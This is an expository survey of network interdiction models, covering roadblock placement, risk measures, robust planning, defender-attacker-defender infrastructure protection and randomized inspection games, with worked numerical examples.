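Finding the best set of roadblocks is still NP-hard when there are several possible evaders. But roadblocks have diminishing returns, because a second roadblock on a path matters only if the first one fails. The interdictor can therefore use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the roadblock that most increases the chance of capture. Gutfraind and colleagues show that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible chance of capture when every roadblock costs the same. This guarantee is far better than any known for reducing the maximum flow.

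The guarantee depends heavily on the evader not reacting. Suppose robbers choose among three roads with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and roadblocks never fail. Roadblocks on the first two roads catch them 80% of the time. But if the robbers hear about the roadblocks on the radio, they will take the third road and escape.

*Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, 2010) models an evader between these extremes, who responds to interdiction imperfectly. At each node, he chooses an arc with probability proportional to exp(−λ · x), where x is the extra cost of going that way compared with the best route. If λ is 0, he chooses each arc with equal probability, and if λ is very large, he almost always takes the cheapest path. With λ = 1 and a choice between routes of cost 3 and 4, he takes the cheaper one 73% of the time.

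The usual plan can backfire against this evader. In their example there are four paths, with costs of 9, 8, 8 and 8.01. The first three share their last arc, and the fourth runs directly to the target. An interdictor who can remove one arc and expects the evader to take the cheapest path removes the shared arc, which raises the cost from 8 to 8.01. But if the evader picks among the available paths with equal probability, his average cost starts at 8.25, and removing the shared arc lowers it to 8.01 because the path of cost 9 is no longer available. The interdictor should instead block one of the paths of cost 8, which raises the average to about 8.34.

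Extra interdiction can help the evader, so the 63% guarantee does not carry over. Greedy selection is also slow, because its running time grows with the number of arcs times the cube of the number of nodes. The paper's faster heuristic repeatedly picks the arc that lies on the largest share of the least-cost paths from the evader's possible starting points. On a grid network with 420 arcs, it did about as well as greedy selection when the evader was fairly predictable, but worse when the evader was more random. The planner also has to estimate λ, and the paper gives no way to do this from data.

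### Averages that hide disasters

Suppose two parallel roads have capacities of 10 and 8, and the interdictor has one attack. An attack on the larger road succeeds with probability 0.9, leaving a flow of 8. If it fails, the flow is 18, so the average is 9. An attack on the smaller road always succeeds and leaves a flow of 10. Attacking the larger road is better on average, but an interdictor who could not tolerate a flow of 18 would attack the smaller one.

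Flow-at-risk, the level that the flow stays at or below with a chosen confidence, can miss this danger because it does not measure how large the flow is when it exceeds that level. At 80% confidence, the flow-at-risk is 8 for the attack on the larger road, because the flow exceeds 8 only 10% of the time.

Conditional value-at-risk is the average flow over the worst outcomes, which at the same 80% confidence are the worst 20% of cases. For the attack on the larger road, half of these cases have a flow of 18 and half have a flow of 8, so the conditional value-at-risk is 13, compared with 10 for the smaller road. If the average covers the worst half of all cases, the two attacks tie at 10. If it covers any smaller share, attacking the smaller road is better for the interdictor.

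*Scenario-Based Optimization of Network Resilience* (2025) uses a formula for this measure that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. If F(s) is the flow in scenario s and ε is the share of cases in the tail, the conditional value-at-risk is the minimum over v of

> v + (1/ε) · Σ p(s) · max(F(s) − v, 0).

In the example, ε is 0.2 and the best v is 8, which gives 8 + 5 · 0.1 · 10 = 13. The formula fits easily into an integer program because a modeller can replace each maximum with a new variable that must be at least F(s) − v and at least 0. Besides v, this adds only one variable and one constraint per scenario.

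Conditional value-at-risk requires the same probabilities as expected flow, but it is more sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare events. It also makes sampling less efficient, because an estimate from 500 scenarios depends mostly on the 25 that make up the worst 5%.

### Paying for variability

When capacities are uncertain, a planner may know their averages and how much they vary, but not the probability of every scenario. In *Successive Quadratic Upper-Bounding for Discrete Mean-Risk Minimization and Network Interdiction*, Atamtürk, Deck and Jeon choose the attack and a cut together to minimize

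> (average remaining capacity of the cut) + Ω · (standard deviation of that capacity),

where Ω expresses the planner's aversion to risk. If the capacities follow a normal distribution, Ω = 1.645 gives a level that the cut's capacity exceeds only 5% of the time. The flow can't exceed the capacity of any cut, so it exceeds that level at most 5% of the time.

In their example, two arcs run from source to sink and the interdictor can remove one. Arc 1 has a capacity of exactly 1. Arc 2 has an average capacity of 0.9, and a standard deviation of 0.5 fits the figures they give. An interdictor who looks only at averages removes arc 1, which leaves an average flow of 0.9. With risk included, arc 2 counts as 0.9 + 0.5 · Ω, so removing it is better whenever Ω is above 0.2, which corresponds to a confidence of only 58%. At 95% confidence, leaving arc 2 gives a flow-at-risk of 1.72, compared with 1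 for leaving arc 1.

The planner needs only averages, variances and correlations, but the choice of Ω still depends on assuming a normal distribution. A larger value, √((1 − ε)/ε), works for every distribution with the same averages, variances and correlations. For ε = 0.05, this raises Ω from 1.645 to 4.36 and the value for arc 2 from 1.72 to 3.08.

The standard deviation contains a square root, which makes the integer program hard to solve. The researchers replace it with (variance/t + t)/2, which is never smaller than the standard deviation and equals it when t is the standard deviation. The problem is much easier with t fixed, so they solve it for several values of t and narrow the range each time.

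On 30 by 30 grids with independent capacities and 95% confidence, the fast method took about 2.5 seconds and came within 1.3% of the best value on average. CPLEX alone solved none of the five problems within an hour. With specialised constraints added, it solved all five in about 22 minutes on average. The fast method does not prove how close its plan is to the best one, and in one setting, with correlated capacities on 20 by 20 grids, its average error was nearly 6%.

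### Guarding against the worst data

A robust model dispenses with probabilities. The planner lists the data that seem possible and picks the plan with the best result in the worst case. If U is the set of possible capacities, the interdictor wants to

> minimize over y the maximum over u in U of F(y, u),

where F(y, u) is the maximum flow that remains after attack y.

In Cormican's example of the three agencies, closing the Nicaragua route leaves the lowest expected flow, 8.3 kg. But if the highest estimate, 20 kg for the flight from Jamaica, is right, 12 kg still arrives. Closing the Jamaica route never leaves more than 10 kg, so a robust planner closes that route instead.

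The result depends entirely on which estimates are on the list. If the police dismiss the estimate of 20 kg, both choices leave 10 kg in the worst case, so the worst case no longer favours either one. A robust planner still has to decide which estimates to take seriously, even without judging how likely each one is.

A plan that assumes every uncertain number takes its worst value may be far too cautious, so modellers often limit how many can do so at once. Chauhan, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Considering Uncertainties in Arc Capacity*, apply such a limit to uncertain capacities and attack costs. They solve a simpler program that gives an upper bound on the worst-case flow. Their heuristics cut the running time by at least 85% on average compared with a leading solver, and one based on Benders decomposition came within 5% of that program's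 optimum in every test. In simulations, the robust plans reduced the maximum flow by up to 89.5% compared with plans that ignored uncertainty, though the typical reduction may be much smaller.

An interdictor can also guard against a range of probability distributions. In *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction*, Sadana and Delage (2020) let such an interdictor choose among plans at random.

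### Trafficking networks that fit the data

In *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026) apply the robust approach to cocaine traffic from Colombia to Mexico. They started with an existing model of Central America with 156 nodes and 1,006 possible links. There was little evidence for the links and none for their capacities. The main data were estimates from a US counterdrug database of how much cocaine passed through 22 administrative regions.

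Many different networks could fit those estimates, so the researchers generated 2,560 candidates. They varied how many long-distance links to keep, how densely to connect nearby places, and the minimum flow on each link. For each candidate, a linear program found flows that matched the regional totals as closely as possible. The researchers kept the 230 networks with an average error of 50% or less.

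For each of the 230 networks, their robust program contains a copy of the minimum cut constraints from Wood's program, adapted to attacks on nodes. All the copies share the same attack variables. The program minimizes z, which must be at least the remaining flow in every network. The copies make the program about 230 times as large as the one for a single network, so computation soon limits how many networks it can include.

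Gupta and colleagues found that the first few interdictions reduced the flow steeply. The best places to interdict differed greatly from one network to another, especially when the budget was small, which is a problem for any planner who relies on a single reconstructed map. However, some places appeared in the best plans for many networks and budgets. This is the most useful finding for a planner who can't tell which network is real.

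They describe the robust plan as near-optimal at low budgets, because the flow it leaves falls within the range of flows that the best plans leave in their own networks. This is a weak test because the range is wide, so a plan can fall within it and still be much worse than the best plan for a particular network. At higher budgets, the robust plan was clearly worse than plans made for individual networks. The researchers leave comparisons with simpler methods to future work, and they assume that every place costs the same to interdict.

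Their capacities probably also make interdiction look more effective than it is. Each link can carry only the flow that the linear program assigned to it, so traffickers have almost no spare capacity for rerouting when a place is closed. Real traffickers can presumably send more along a road than they do now. All 230 networks share this assumption, so making a plan robust across them does not protect against the assumption being wrong.

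### Making the worst case easier to compute

Rezaei and Wei (2026), in *Robust Network Enhancement: Formulations and Approximations*, study upgrades to a network whose costs and benefits are uncertain. One version of their problem is equivalent to interdiction with a fixed target. In terms of shortest paths, the interdictor pays to delay arcs until every route takes at least L hours. If r(e) is the cost of delaying arc e, the problem is to

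> minimize over y the largest possible total cost Σ r(e) · y(e)
>
> subject to Σ (c(e) + d(e) · y(e)) ≥ L on every route, for all possible travel times c.

They prove that the planner needs constraints only for routes that could fall short of L before any delays. Much like Benders decomposition, their algorithm adds these constraints as needed. It finds them by searching for a route and a set of travel times that together violate the target.

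That search is the bottleneck. With fixed travel times it would be an ordinary shortest-path problem, but here the algorithm has to choose the route and the times together, so the problem contains products of unknowns. The usual way of removing these products weakens the relaxation. In a small example about connecting three points with two links, the true worst case is 4 and the relaxation gives 0.

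Rezaei and Wei therefore let every number take its worst value at once, which they call a box approximation. Suppose a route has two arcs that normally take 10 hours each. Either may be up to 2 hours faster, but the total saving can't exceed 2 hours, so the fastest possible journey takes 18 hours. The box approximation ignores the limit on the total and gives 16 hours. Without that limit, the search is again an ordinary shortest-path problem, and any plan that meets the target in the approximation also meets it when the limit applies.

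The approximate plan provably costs no more than the best exact plan for a target of (1 + λ) · L. The number λ depends on how much the data can vary, and it never exceeds the largest relative variation of any one number, however large the network. In the example, λ is 0.125. If the target is 18 hours, the route already meets it and the exact plan costs nothing, but the approximate plan still includes the cost of 2 hours of delay. The guarantee allows this because it compares the approximate plan with an exact plan for a target of 20.25 hours, so a small λ doesn't ensure a small increase in cost.

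The same thing happened in their tests, which used random networks and spanning trees (sets of links that connect every node without loops) instead of routes. In one setting with 80 nodes, 240 links and data that could vary by 1%, the approximation cut the average time from 1,759 seconds to 17 and raised the cost by 7%. When the data could vary by 5%, the approximation often raised the cost by 20% to 50%. The targets were only 5% or 10% above the network's normal value, so an extra margin of 5% could double the improvement that the planner had to buy. Most of the hardest problems, with 100 nodes and 300 links, reached the one-hour limit even with the approximation.

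Rezaei and Wei also study a version of their problem with no opponent, in which the owner upgrades a network to improve its best structure instead of its worst one, while still allowing for bad data. They prove that a program that upgrades only links in the chosen structure has a relaxation at least as tight as the standard program's. In tests with up to 500 nodes, neither program was consistently faster, but both always came within 1% of a proven optimum. The largest networks in the interdiction tests had a fifth as many nodes, and the search for the opponent's worst response took most of the effort in those tests.

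## How does interdiction become a plan for protecting infrastructure?

The owner of a network can also solve the interdictor's problem. Finding the worst attack on a power grid or road system shows its owner which components would be most damaging to lose together. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) took this defensive view of interdiction in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*. As military planners, they had experience both targeting enemy infrastructure and defending their own side's.

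Engineers usually check whether any single failure would cripple a system, or estimate how probable each combination of failures is. These methods make sense for accidents, but an attacker can choose a combination that would almost never fail by chance. Brown and colleagues therefore judge a set of components by how much worse the whole system performs without it, once the operator is running the remaining components as well as possible.

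### Three models

Here w is the defender's plan, y is the attack, and x represents the operator's activities, such as the flows on a network. C is the cost of running the system, including a penalty for any demand the operator can't meet.

The attacker-defender model is the interdiction problem of the earlier sections, written in terms of cost:

> maximize over y the minimum over x of C(y, x).

Its "defender" is really the operator, who takes no protective action. Brown and colleagues admit that the name is a misnomer.

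The defender-attacker model adds protection but leaves out the operator. If v(k) is the loss from a successful attack on asset k, w(k) is 1 if the defender protects it, and y(k) is 1 if the attacker strikes it, the defender wants to

> minimize over w the maximum over y of Σ v(k) · (1 − w(k)) · y(k).

This suits separate targets whose losses simply add up, such as a city's subway stations. It can't represent an operator who reroutes traffic.

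The defender-attacker-defender model has all three stages:

> minimize over w the maximum over y of the minimum over x of C(w, y, x).

Each player sees every earlier move and anticipates the later ones:

| Model | First move | Second move | Third move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker-defender | The attacker strikes | The operator sees the damage and runs what is left | None |
| Defender-attacker | The defender protects | The attacker sees the defences and strikes | None |
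| Defender-attacker-defender | The defender protects | The attacker sees the defences and strikes | The operator sees both and runs what is left |

Suppose the defender of the three parallel roads, with capacities 10, 8 and 6, can make one road invulnerable before the attacker destroys one. The operator now maximizes flow instead of minimizing cost, so minimization and maximization swap throughout the model.

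| Protected road | Attacker's target | Flow left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 10 | 14 |

The defender should protect the road of capacity 10. This saves only 2 truckloads a day, because the attacker attacks the road of capacity 8 instead.

### Why ranked lists fail

Military planners typically rank assets by priority, and their superiors decide how many to protect. Brown and colleagues consider this fundamentally flawed. Anyone who follows the ranking will always protect the top asset, but in many systems the best pair of assets to protect doesn't include the best single one.

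The earlier example of the highway and tunnel shows why. An attacker with one strike should destroy the tunnel, which leaves the highway's 10 truckloads a day. With two strikes, the attacker should destroy both of the highway's parallel bridges, which leaves the tunnel's 8, so the best pair of targets doesn't include the best single target.

The best defence also changes with the number of strikes. A defender who can protect one asset should protect the tunnel if the attacker has one strike, since the attacker can then only destroy a bridge and 18 truckloads still arrive. If the attacker has two strikes, the defender should protect a bridge, because 10 truckloads then arrive, compared with 8 if the defender protects the tunnel.

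In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown and colleagues give an example without an attacker. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but a town with two would station them in two other places.

A ranked list works when losses are additive and every asset takes the same resources to protect or attack, as with the three roads. It can fail when one component can substitute for another.

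A natural rule of thumb is to find the worst attack on the undefended system, protect everything it hits, and spend the rest of the budget as well as possible. Brown and colleagues tested this rule on a hypothetical power grid of 48 nodes and 69 power lines that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes for such studies. The attacker could cut four lines, the defender could protect eight, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000.

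| Defence | Cost per hour after the worst remaining attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | $915,023 |
| Rule of thumb | $538,192 |
| Best plan | $421,028 |

The rule of thumb, which protects all four lines in the original worst attack, costs almost 28% more than the best plan, which protects only two of them. Under the best plan, the attacker leaves the other two alone, presumably because they mattered mainly in combination with the protected ones. Protecting them as well uses up defences that would do more good elsewhere.

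Planners may still need a priority list, because they often don't know the budget in advance. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) suggests solving the problem for a range of budgets and counting how often each component appears in the solutions. A planner can also require each larger plan to include the smaller one, then compare it with the unrestricted plan to see how much less effective it is. The same method shows how much a political demand, such as protecting a famous landmark, weakens the plan.

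### Why three stages rarely merge into one

An attacker-defender model becomes a single program because the dual of the operator's linear problem merges with the attacker's maximization.

A defender who moves first wants to minimize the value that the merged problem maximizes. Combining the two into a single minimization would require a second dual, but the merged problem contains whole-number attack variables, and a mixed-integer program generally has no linear dual with the same optimal value. Dropping the whole-number requirement would mean planning against an unrealistic attacker who can split one attack between several targets.

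The defender-attacker model has the same difficulty in principle, but not in every case. If every attack takes the same amount of resources, the attacker hits the most valuable unprotected assets. Fractional attacks wouldn't improve on that, so the relaxation gives the right answer and its dual can be used.

Checking a solution is also harder with three stages. One maximum flow calculation shows how much flow an attack leaves, but to confirm that a defence guarantees a given flow, the planner has to rule out every possible attack, which is NP-hard. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) points out that most studies of interdiction stop at proving NP-hardness. The paper places many multi-stage problems in classes above NP, which most researchers believe are harder still.

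*An Exact Method for Fortification Games* (2021) rewrites the three-stage problem exactly as a single program that contains only the defence variables. The program uses constraints called fortification cuts, which the algorithm generates during the search. In practice this is still a form of decomposition, since finding the cuts means working out how the attacker would respond.

### Solving three stages by decomposition

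The method that Alderson and colleagues published in 2011 starts from a simple observation. The operator sees the attack before responding, so a planner with a list of attacks y1, …, yK could write down a separate response to each in advance. Call these responses x1, …, xK. The problem is then to

> minimize over w and x1, …, xK the largest of C(w, y1, x1), …, C(w, yK, xK).

The defender and operator now minimize together, and the only maximum left is over a list. A complete list would be far too long, because each attack needs its own copy of the operator's problem. The algorithm therefore builds the list as it goes:

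1. Start with no defences and an empty list.
2. Find the worst attack on the current defences. This is an attacker-defender problem, which Benders decomposition can solve. The result is what the current defences guarantee.
3. Add that attack to the list.
4. Solve the master problem: choose the defences, and a response to each listed attack, that give the best result in the worst listed case. No defence can guarantee a better result than this, because the attacker can use any attack on the list.
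5. Stop if the best guarantee so far is close enough to this limit. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new defences.

Suppose the attacker has two strikes against the highway and tunnel, and the defender can protect one asset. With no defences, the attacker destroys both bridges and 8 truckloads arrive. If that were the only possible attack, protecting bridge A would let 18 through, so the master problem selects that defence. The attacker responds by destroying bridge B and the tunnel, and only 10 arrive. No single defence guarantees more than 10 against both attacks, so the algorithm stops and selects bridge A for protection.

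The 2006 method of Brown and colleagues has a smaller master problem, which contains no copies of the operator's problem. It estimates from dual values how much each defence would recover after a known attack. For the attack on both bridges, the estimate would be

> flow ≤ 8 + 10 · w(A) + 10 · w(B).

This is correct if the defender protects one bridge. If the defender protects both, it allows a flow of 28, although the highway and tunnel can carry only 18. Alderson and colleagues avoid this error by recalculating the operator's response, but their master problem grows with every attack.

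The planner can save time by solving each attacker-defender problem only approximately. The same attack may then come up twice, and the algorithm would get stuck in a loop. Alderson and colleagues prevent this by temporarily excluding the attacks already on the list whenever one repeats.

### Defending the bridges of Königsberg

Alderson and colleagues tested their algorithm on the seven bridges of Königsberg, made famous by Leonhard Euler, using invented traffic data. In the model, 7,600 people cross the city in a morning, and each road and bridge gets slower as more people use it. The operator's stage uses a standard traffic model to find the routes that minimize total travel time. The attacker can target only bridges and cannot damage protected ones.

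The average trip takes 37.6 minutes with every bridge open. Losing the most damaging bridge, c, adds 9.2 minutes, not much more than the 7.1 minutes from losing a random bridge. The busiest bridge is only the third most damaging to lose. Losing the most damaging pair, c and d, adds 44.5 minutes, compared with 18.9 for a random pair.

These are the best defences against two attacks:

| Bridges protected | Best choice | Worst remaining attack | Average trip |
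| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | c, d | 82.1 minutes |
| 1 | c | a, b | 75.9 minutes |
| 2 | b, d | c, g | 65.3 minutes |
| 3 | b, c, d | a, f | 58.9 minutes |
| 4 | b, c, f, g | a, d | 55.0 minutes |

Bridge c is the best choice if the city can protect only one bridge, and it is also in the best set of three, but it is not in the best pair. A city that protected c first and later found money for a second bridge could therefore not end up with the best pair.

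The first protected bridge saves 6.2 minutes and the second saves 10.6, so the diminishing returns that Alderson and colleagues see in these results hold only from the second bridge on. A planner who extrapolated from one defence would underestimate the value of a larger budget.

The algorithm solved between 3 and 12 attacker-defender problems for each row with a defence, while trying every possible defence would have required between 7 and 35. Computing the results for two and three attacks took less than 20 minutes in total on a laptop. The example shows that the method works, but it is too small to indicate much about how the method would perform on a large city.

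The first stage can also include new construction. When the planner protects one bridge and faces two attacks, upgrading two roads cuts the average trip from 75.9 minutes to 68.5, while building a new, invulnerable bridge cuts it to 53.5. The new bridge matters even more against three attacks, because without it they can cut the city in two whichever single bridge the planner protects.

### Fortifying warehouses

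Some systems depend on facilities more than on the links between them. Church, Scaparra and Middleton introduced the r-interdiction median problem in 2004, and Scaparra and Church later added a stage of protection, which they call fortification. Each customer is served by the nearest surviving facility. The defender fortifies q facilities, the attacker destroys r of the others, and the defender wants to

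> minimize over w the maximum over y of Σ (demand of customer i) · (distance from i to the nearest surviving facility).

Suppose three towns lie along a road at kilometres 0, 10 and 40. Each has a warehouse, and they need 5, 5 and 2 truckloads a day. Deliveries within a town cost nothing. The table gives the worst total distance, in truckload-kilometres, when the defender can fortify one warehouse:

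| Fortified warehouse | After one attack | After two attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 350 |
| Kilometre 0 | 60 | 130 |
| Kilometre 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Kilometre 40 | 50 | 350 |

If the attacker can destroy only one warehouse, the defender should fortify the remote one, even though its town needs the least. If the attacker can destroy two, fortifying the remote warehouse doesn't help, because the attacker destroys the other two and everything has to come from kilometre 40. In that case, the defender should fortify the middle warehouse.

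Alderson and colleagues warn that such a model is only a stand-in for a real distribution system. For instance, the basic version lets one warehouse supply every customer, which a real warehouse may be unable to do. They would want a validated model of supply, production and distribution before anyone spent money on protection.

A defender can also choose where to build the facilities. In *Edge downgrades in the maximal covering location problem* (2025), the planner places a fixed number of facilities, an attacker with a limited budget lengthens roads, and a customer counts as covered only if a facility is still within a set distance.

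### An attacker who knows everything

All three models assume that the attacker knows the system, sees the defences and predicts the operator's response perfectly. In 2006, Brown and colleagues called this assumption "strong but prudent". The models calculate the damage from the worst attack once the defences are in place, so an attacker who knows less can't do more harm than they predict.

Alderson and colleagues reject probabilistic risk assessment, which scores attacks using estimates of how likely each one is. They do so partly because an attacker who sees the defences will change plans, which makes a fixed probability misleading. They also assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, because any other goal would have to come from expert guesses that nobody can check.

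One objection to planning for the worst case is that it wastes money on attacks that will probably never happen. In 2014, Alderson and colleagues reported that when they asked a grid operator about losing several components at once, the operator replied, "Oh, that just can't happen", reasoning that single failures were rare and quick to repair. They counter with the example of an American railway that nearly went bankrupt in the late 1990s, when a derailment, maintenance, labour trouble and problems at competing railways coincided. This example shows that improbable combinations do occur, but it doesn't establish how much to spend preparing for them.

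Preparing for the worst case limits the damage a weaker attacker can do, but a different defence might have worked much better against that attacker. Suppose the defender of the highway and tunnel prepares for two strikes by protecting a bridge. Then 10 truckloads arrive whether the attacker strikes once or twice. Protecting the tunnel would have let 18 arrive after one strike and 8 after two. Protecting the bridge therefore gets 8 fewer truckloads through if there is one strike, and only 2 more if there are two. On average, protecting the tunnel gets more through if the chance of a second strike is below 80%.

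In the warehouse example, fortifying the middle warehouse instead of the remote one adds 10 truckload-kilometres if there is one attack and saves 240 if there are two. It is the better choice unless the chance of facing only one attack is above 96%.

A planner can find out which kind of system this is by solving the model for several attack budgets, as Brown and colleagues recommend. Alderson and colleagues plot the results as "resilience curves", which show how performance falls as the number of attacks rises. In the 1955 Soviet railway network, four attacks cut capacity from 163,000 tons to about 50,000. Protecting six sections of track raises the remaining capacity to just over 80,000 tons. The curves let budget holders see how much performance each level of protection preserves before they judge how many attacks to prepare for.

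The standard models assume a worst-case attacker, but they also assume that the operator responds as well as possible and that protection never fails. If either of the last two assumptions is wrong, the damage can exceed the worst case the models predict. However, a defender who can hide some defences or move guards at random may do better than predicted.

### Where chance can enter

*A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems*, by Affar and Medal, is about protection that may fail. In their example, each side has six units to distribute over a network's arcs, with at most two per arc. The chance of destroying an attacked arc is the attacker's share of the units there. An arc with two units of protection and one attacking unit has a one in three chance of destruction, and an attacked arc with no protection is certain to be destroyed.

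The standard model assumes perfect protection, so it puts two units on each of three arcs and predicts a flow of 30. But if protection can fail, the attacker responds to this plan by spreading attacks over five arcs, including two of the protected ones, and the expected flow is 10. A plan that allows for failure protects five arcs and raises the expected flow to about 19.7. The algorithm finds such plans by splitting groups of scenarios, as in the sequential approximation algorithm. On the test problems that both methods could solve, it was up to 66 times faster than a single program listing every scenario.

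*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives a formula for defending facilities against air attack. Let p be the chance that one defence unit stops one attacking unit, and let w(k) and y(k) now be the numbers of defence and attacking units at facility k. The expected loss is

> Σ v(k) · (1 − (1 − (1 − p)^w(k))^y(k)).

The innermost power is the chance that an attacking unit gets past every defence unit. One minus that is the chance that the defences stop that unit, and the outer power is the chance that they stop all the attacking units. The facility is lost if any attacking unit gets through.

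Suppose two facilities are worth 10 and 6, one attacking unit is heading for each, and p is one half. With three defence units, placing two at the first facility and one at the second gives an expected loss of 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. Placing all three at the first gives 1.25 + 6 = 7.25. This model assumes the attack plan is known, so it accounts for chance in the defence but not for an attacker who reacts to how the defence units are placed.

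When the strength of a disruption is uncertain, planners must also decide how much protection each place needs. *Fortifying Distribution Network Nodes Subject to Network-Based Disruptions* (2025) notes that most studies consider only no protection or one fixed level. It develops an algorithm for fortifying the nodes of a tree-shaped network under this uncertainty.

In the second stage, the planner may not know who the attacker is. If attacker s has probability p(s) and can carry out any attack in the set Y(s), the defender can

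> minimize over w the sum Σ p(s) · (the maximum over y in Y(s) of the minimum over x of C(w, y, x)).

The 80% and 96% thresholds above come from this calculation, with one attacker who can strike once and another who can strike twice. *p-median location interdiction on trees* (2023) cites work on the warehouse version, called the "stochastic r-interdiction median problem with fortification". *Electric power system security* (2025) plans the defence of a grid against several possible attackers, each of whom picks the most damaging attack from a separate list. Its algorithm adds attacks to the problem as needed, much like that of Alderson and colleagues.

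An attacker who is unsure of the result may also gamble. Suppose one attack is certain to cause the operator a loss of 5, and another has a one in three chance of causing a loss of 12. The second causes an average loss of only 4, so a cautious attacker chooses the first. A planner who expects caution may leave the second target unprotected against an attacker who hopes to cause the larger loss. *Distributionally Risk-Receptive and Robust Multistage Stochastic Integer Programs and Interdiction Models* (2024) argues for this reason that assuming a risk-averse attacker is optimistic from the defender's point of view.

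The third stage can involve uncertainty if the operator doesn't know the full extent of the damage. Rezaei and Wei describe work by Azizi and Seifi in which the operator must choose a route knowing which roads the attacker has hit but not how badly. Alderson and colleagues suggest using a simulation as the operator's model when the system itself behaves randomly. This takes more computation, and even without randomness, a three-stage solution applies only to the budgets and demand it was calculated for. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) notes that the model must be solved again whenever a grid's load or either side's budget changes.

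For storms and accidents, the planner can replace the attacker with a probability distribution and

> minimize over w the expected value of the minimum over x of C(w, y, x),

where y is now random damage. This is an ordinary two-stage stochastic program, and historical records can supply the probabilities. But Alderson and colleagues warn that the components it picks out as critical often differ from those in the worst attack. Most owners have to prepare for both, and in 2014 they considered it an open question how to combine the two aims.

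Earlier work by Grass and colleagues on cyberattacks against hospitals minimized the expected harm over a set of possible attacks. Helfrich and Grass (2026), in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks*, plan for the worst attack instead, because they want the hospitals to cope with any attack. The defender first divides a budget between stronger IT security, backup capacity and agreements between hospitals to take each other's patients. The attacker then disables computer systems at several hospitals at once, and the defender reschedules treatment afterward. The model counts delayed and unmet treatment over time, so it also measures how quickly the hospitals recover. In a case study based on German data, the best plans strengthened IT at all hospitals and combined cooperation with backup capacity, especially in cities, where transfers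 are quick.

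## How do interdiction models relate to Stackelberg security games?

Classic stochastic interdiction models and Stackelberg security games differ in what they treat as random. In the classic interdiction models, the interdictor chooses one plan before knowing how well it will work. The only randomness is in events the players don't control, such as whether an attack works or a detector misses a smuggler. Stackelberg security games also let the defender choose a plan at random, as when a police chief draws each day's patrol route. The attacker knows the probability of each plan but not which one was drawn.

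*Network Interdiction*, a textbook chapter by Washburn (2014), divides interdiction models by whether the network's user knows what the interdictor has done. Randomizing can help when the interdictor can keep its actions secret.

### Inspecting one road at random

Washburn and Wood's 1995 article, *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, includes both kinds of chance. An interdictor inspects one arc, and an evader chooses a path from source to sink without knowing which one. If the path includes the inspected arc e, the interdictor detects the evader with a known probability p(e), and otherwise the evader gets through undetected.

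Let x(e) be the probability that the interdictor inspects arc e. It inspects only one arc at a time, so its chances of detecting the evader on the different arcs of a path simply add up. The interdictor wants to

> maximize over x the minimum over all paths P of Σ p(e) · x(e), summed over the arcs of P.

A network can have too many paths to list, but one number per arc is enough to describe the evader's strategy. Let f(e) be the probability that his path uses arc e. These probabilities form a flow of one unit from source to sink. An interdictor who inspects arc e catches the evader with probability p(e) · f(e), so the evader wants to minimize the largest of these products, v.

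The condition p(e) · f(e) ≤ v is the same as f(e)/v ≤ 1/p(e), so the values f(e)/v form a flow of 1/v units through a network in which each arc e has capacity 1/p(e). A larger flow gives a smaller v, so if the maximum flow is F, the evader can keep the chance of detection down to 1/F.

The interdictor can guarantee the same number. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, some cut has capacity F. The interdictor inspects only the arcs of that cut, each with probability

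> x(e) = (1/p(e)) / F.

These probabilities sum to 1, because the capacities in the cut sum to F. Every path crosses the cut, and the chance of detection on the crossing arc is p(e) · x(e) = 1/F. Neither player can improve on this, so both strategies are optimal, and one maximum flow calculation is enough to find them.

Suppose three parallel roads have detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 and capacities of 2, 2 and 4, so the maximum flow is 8.

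| Road | Detection probability | Capacity | Inspection probability | Chance of catching an evader on this road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.125 |

The interdictor spends half its time on road 3, where inspections are least effective. If it divided its time equally among the three roads, the chance of detection on road 3 would fall to 0.083, and the evader would take that road.

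Randomizing is unnecessary if every path runs through one good place to inspect. Suppose the three roads meet at a bridge where the detection probability is 0.2. The bridge has capacity 5, less than the roads' total of 8, so it is the minimum cut. The interdictor should always inspect the bridge, even though each inspection is less reliable there than on roads 1 and 2. If the detection probability at the bridge were only 0.1, its capacity would be 10 and the interdictor should inspect the roads instead.

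### More than one checkpoint

In *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, Tsai, Yin and colleagues prove that if the smallest cut has k arcs and the interdictor has r ≤ k checkpoints that never miss, the best possible chance of capture is r/k. The interdictor achieves this by placing its checkpoints on r arcs of the cut chosen at random. It can't do better, because the network also contains k paths that share no arcs. An evader who picks one of these paths at random meets a checkpoint with probability at most r/k, since each checkpoint can block only one of them.

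With imperfect detection, the minimum cut still gives the answer under certain conditions. Two inspectors on the three roads should cover road 3 all the time and each of the others half the time, which doubles the chance of detection to 0.25. If each road has room for only one inspector, a third does not raise this chance, because road 3 is already covered and the evader can always take it.

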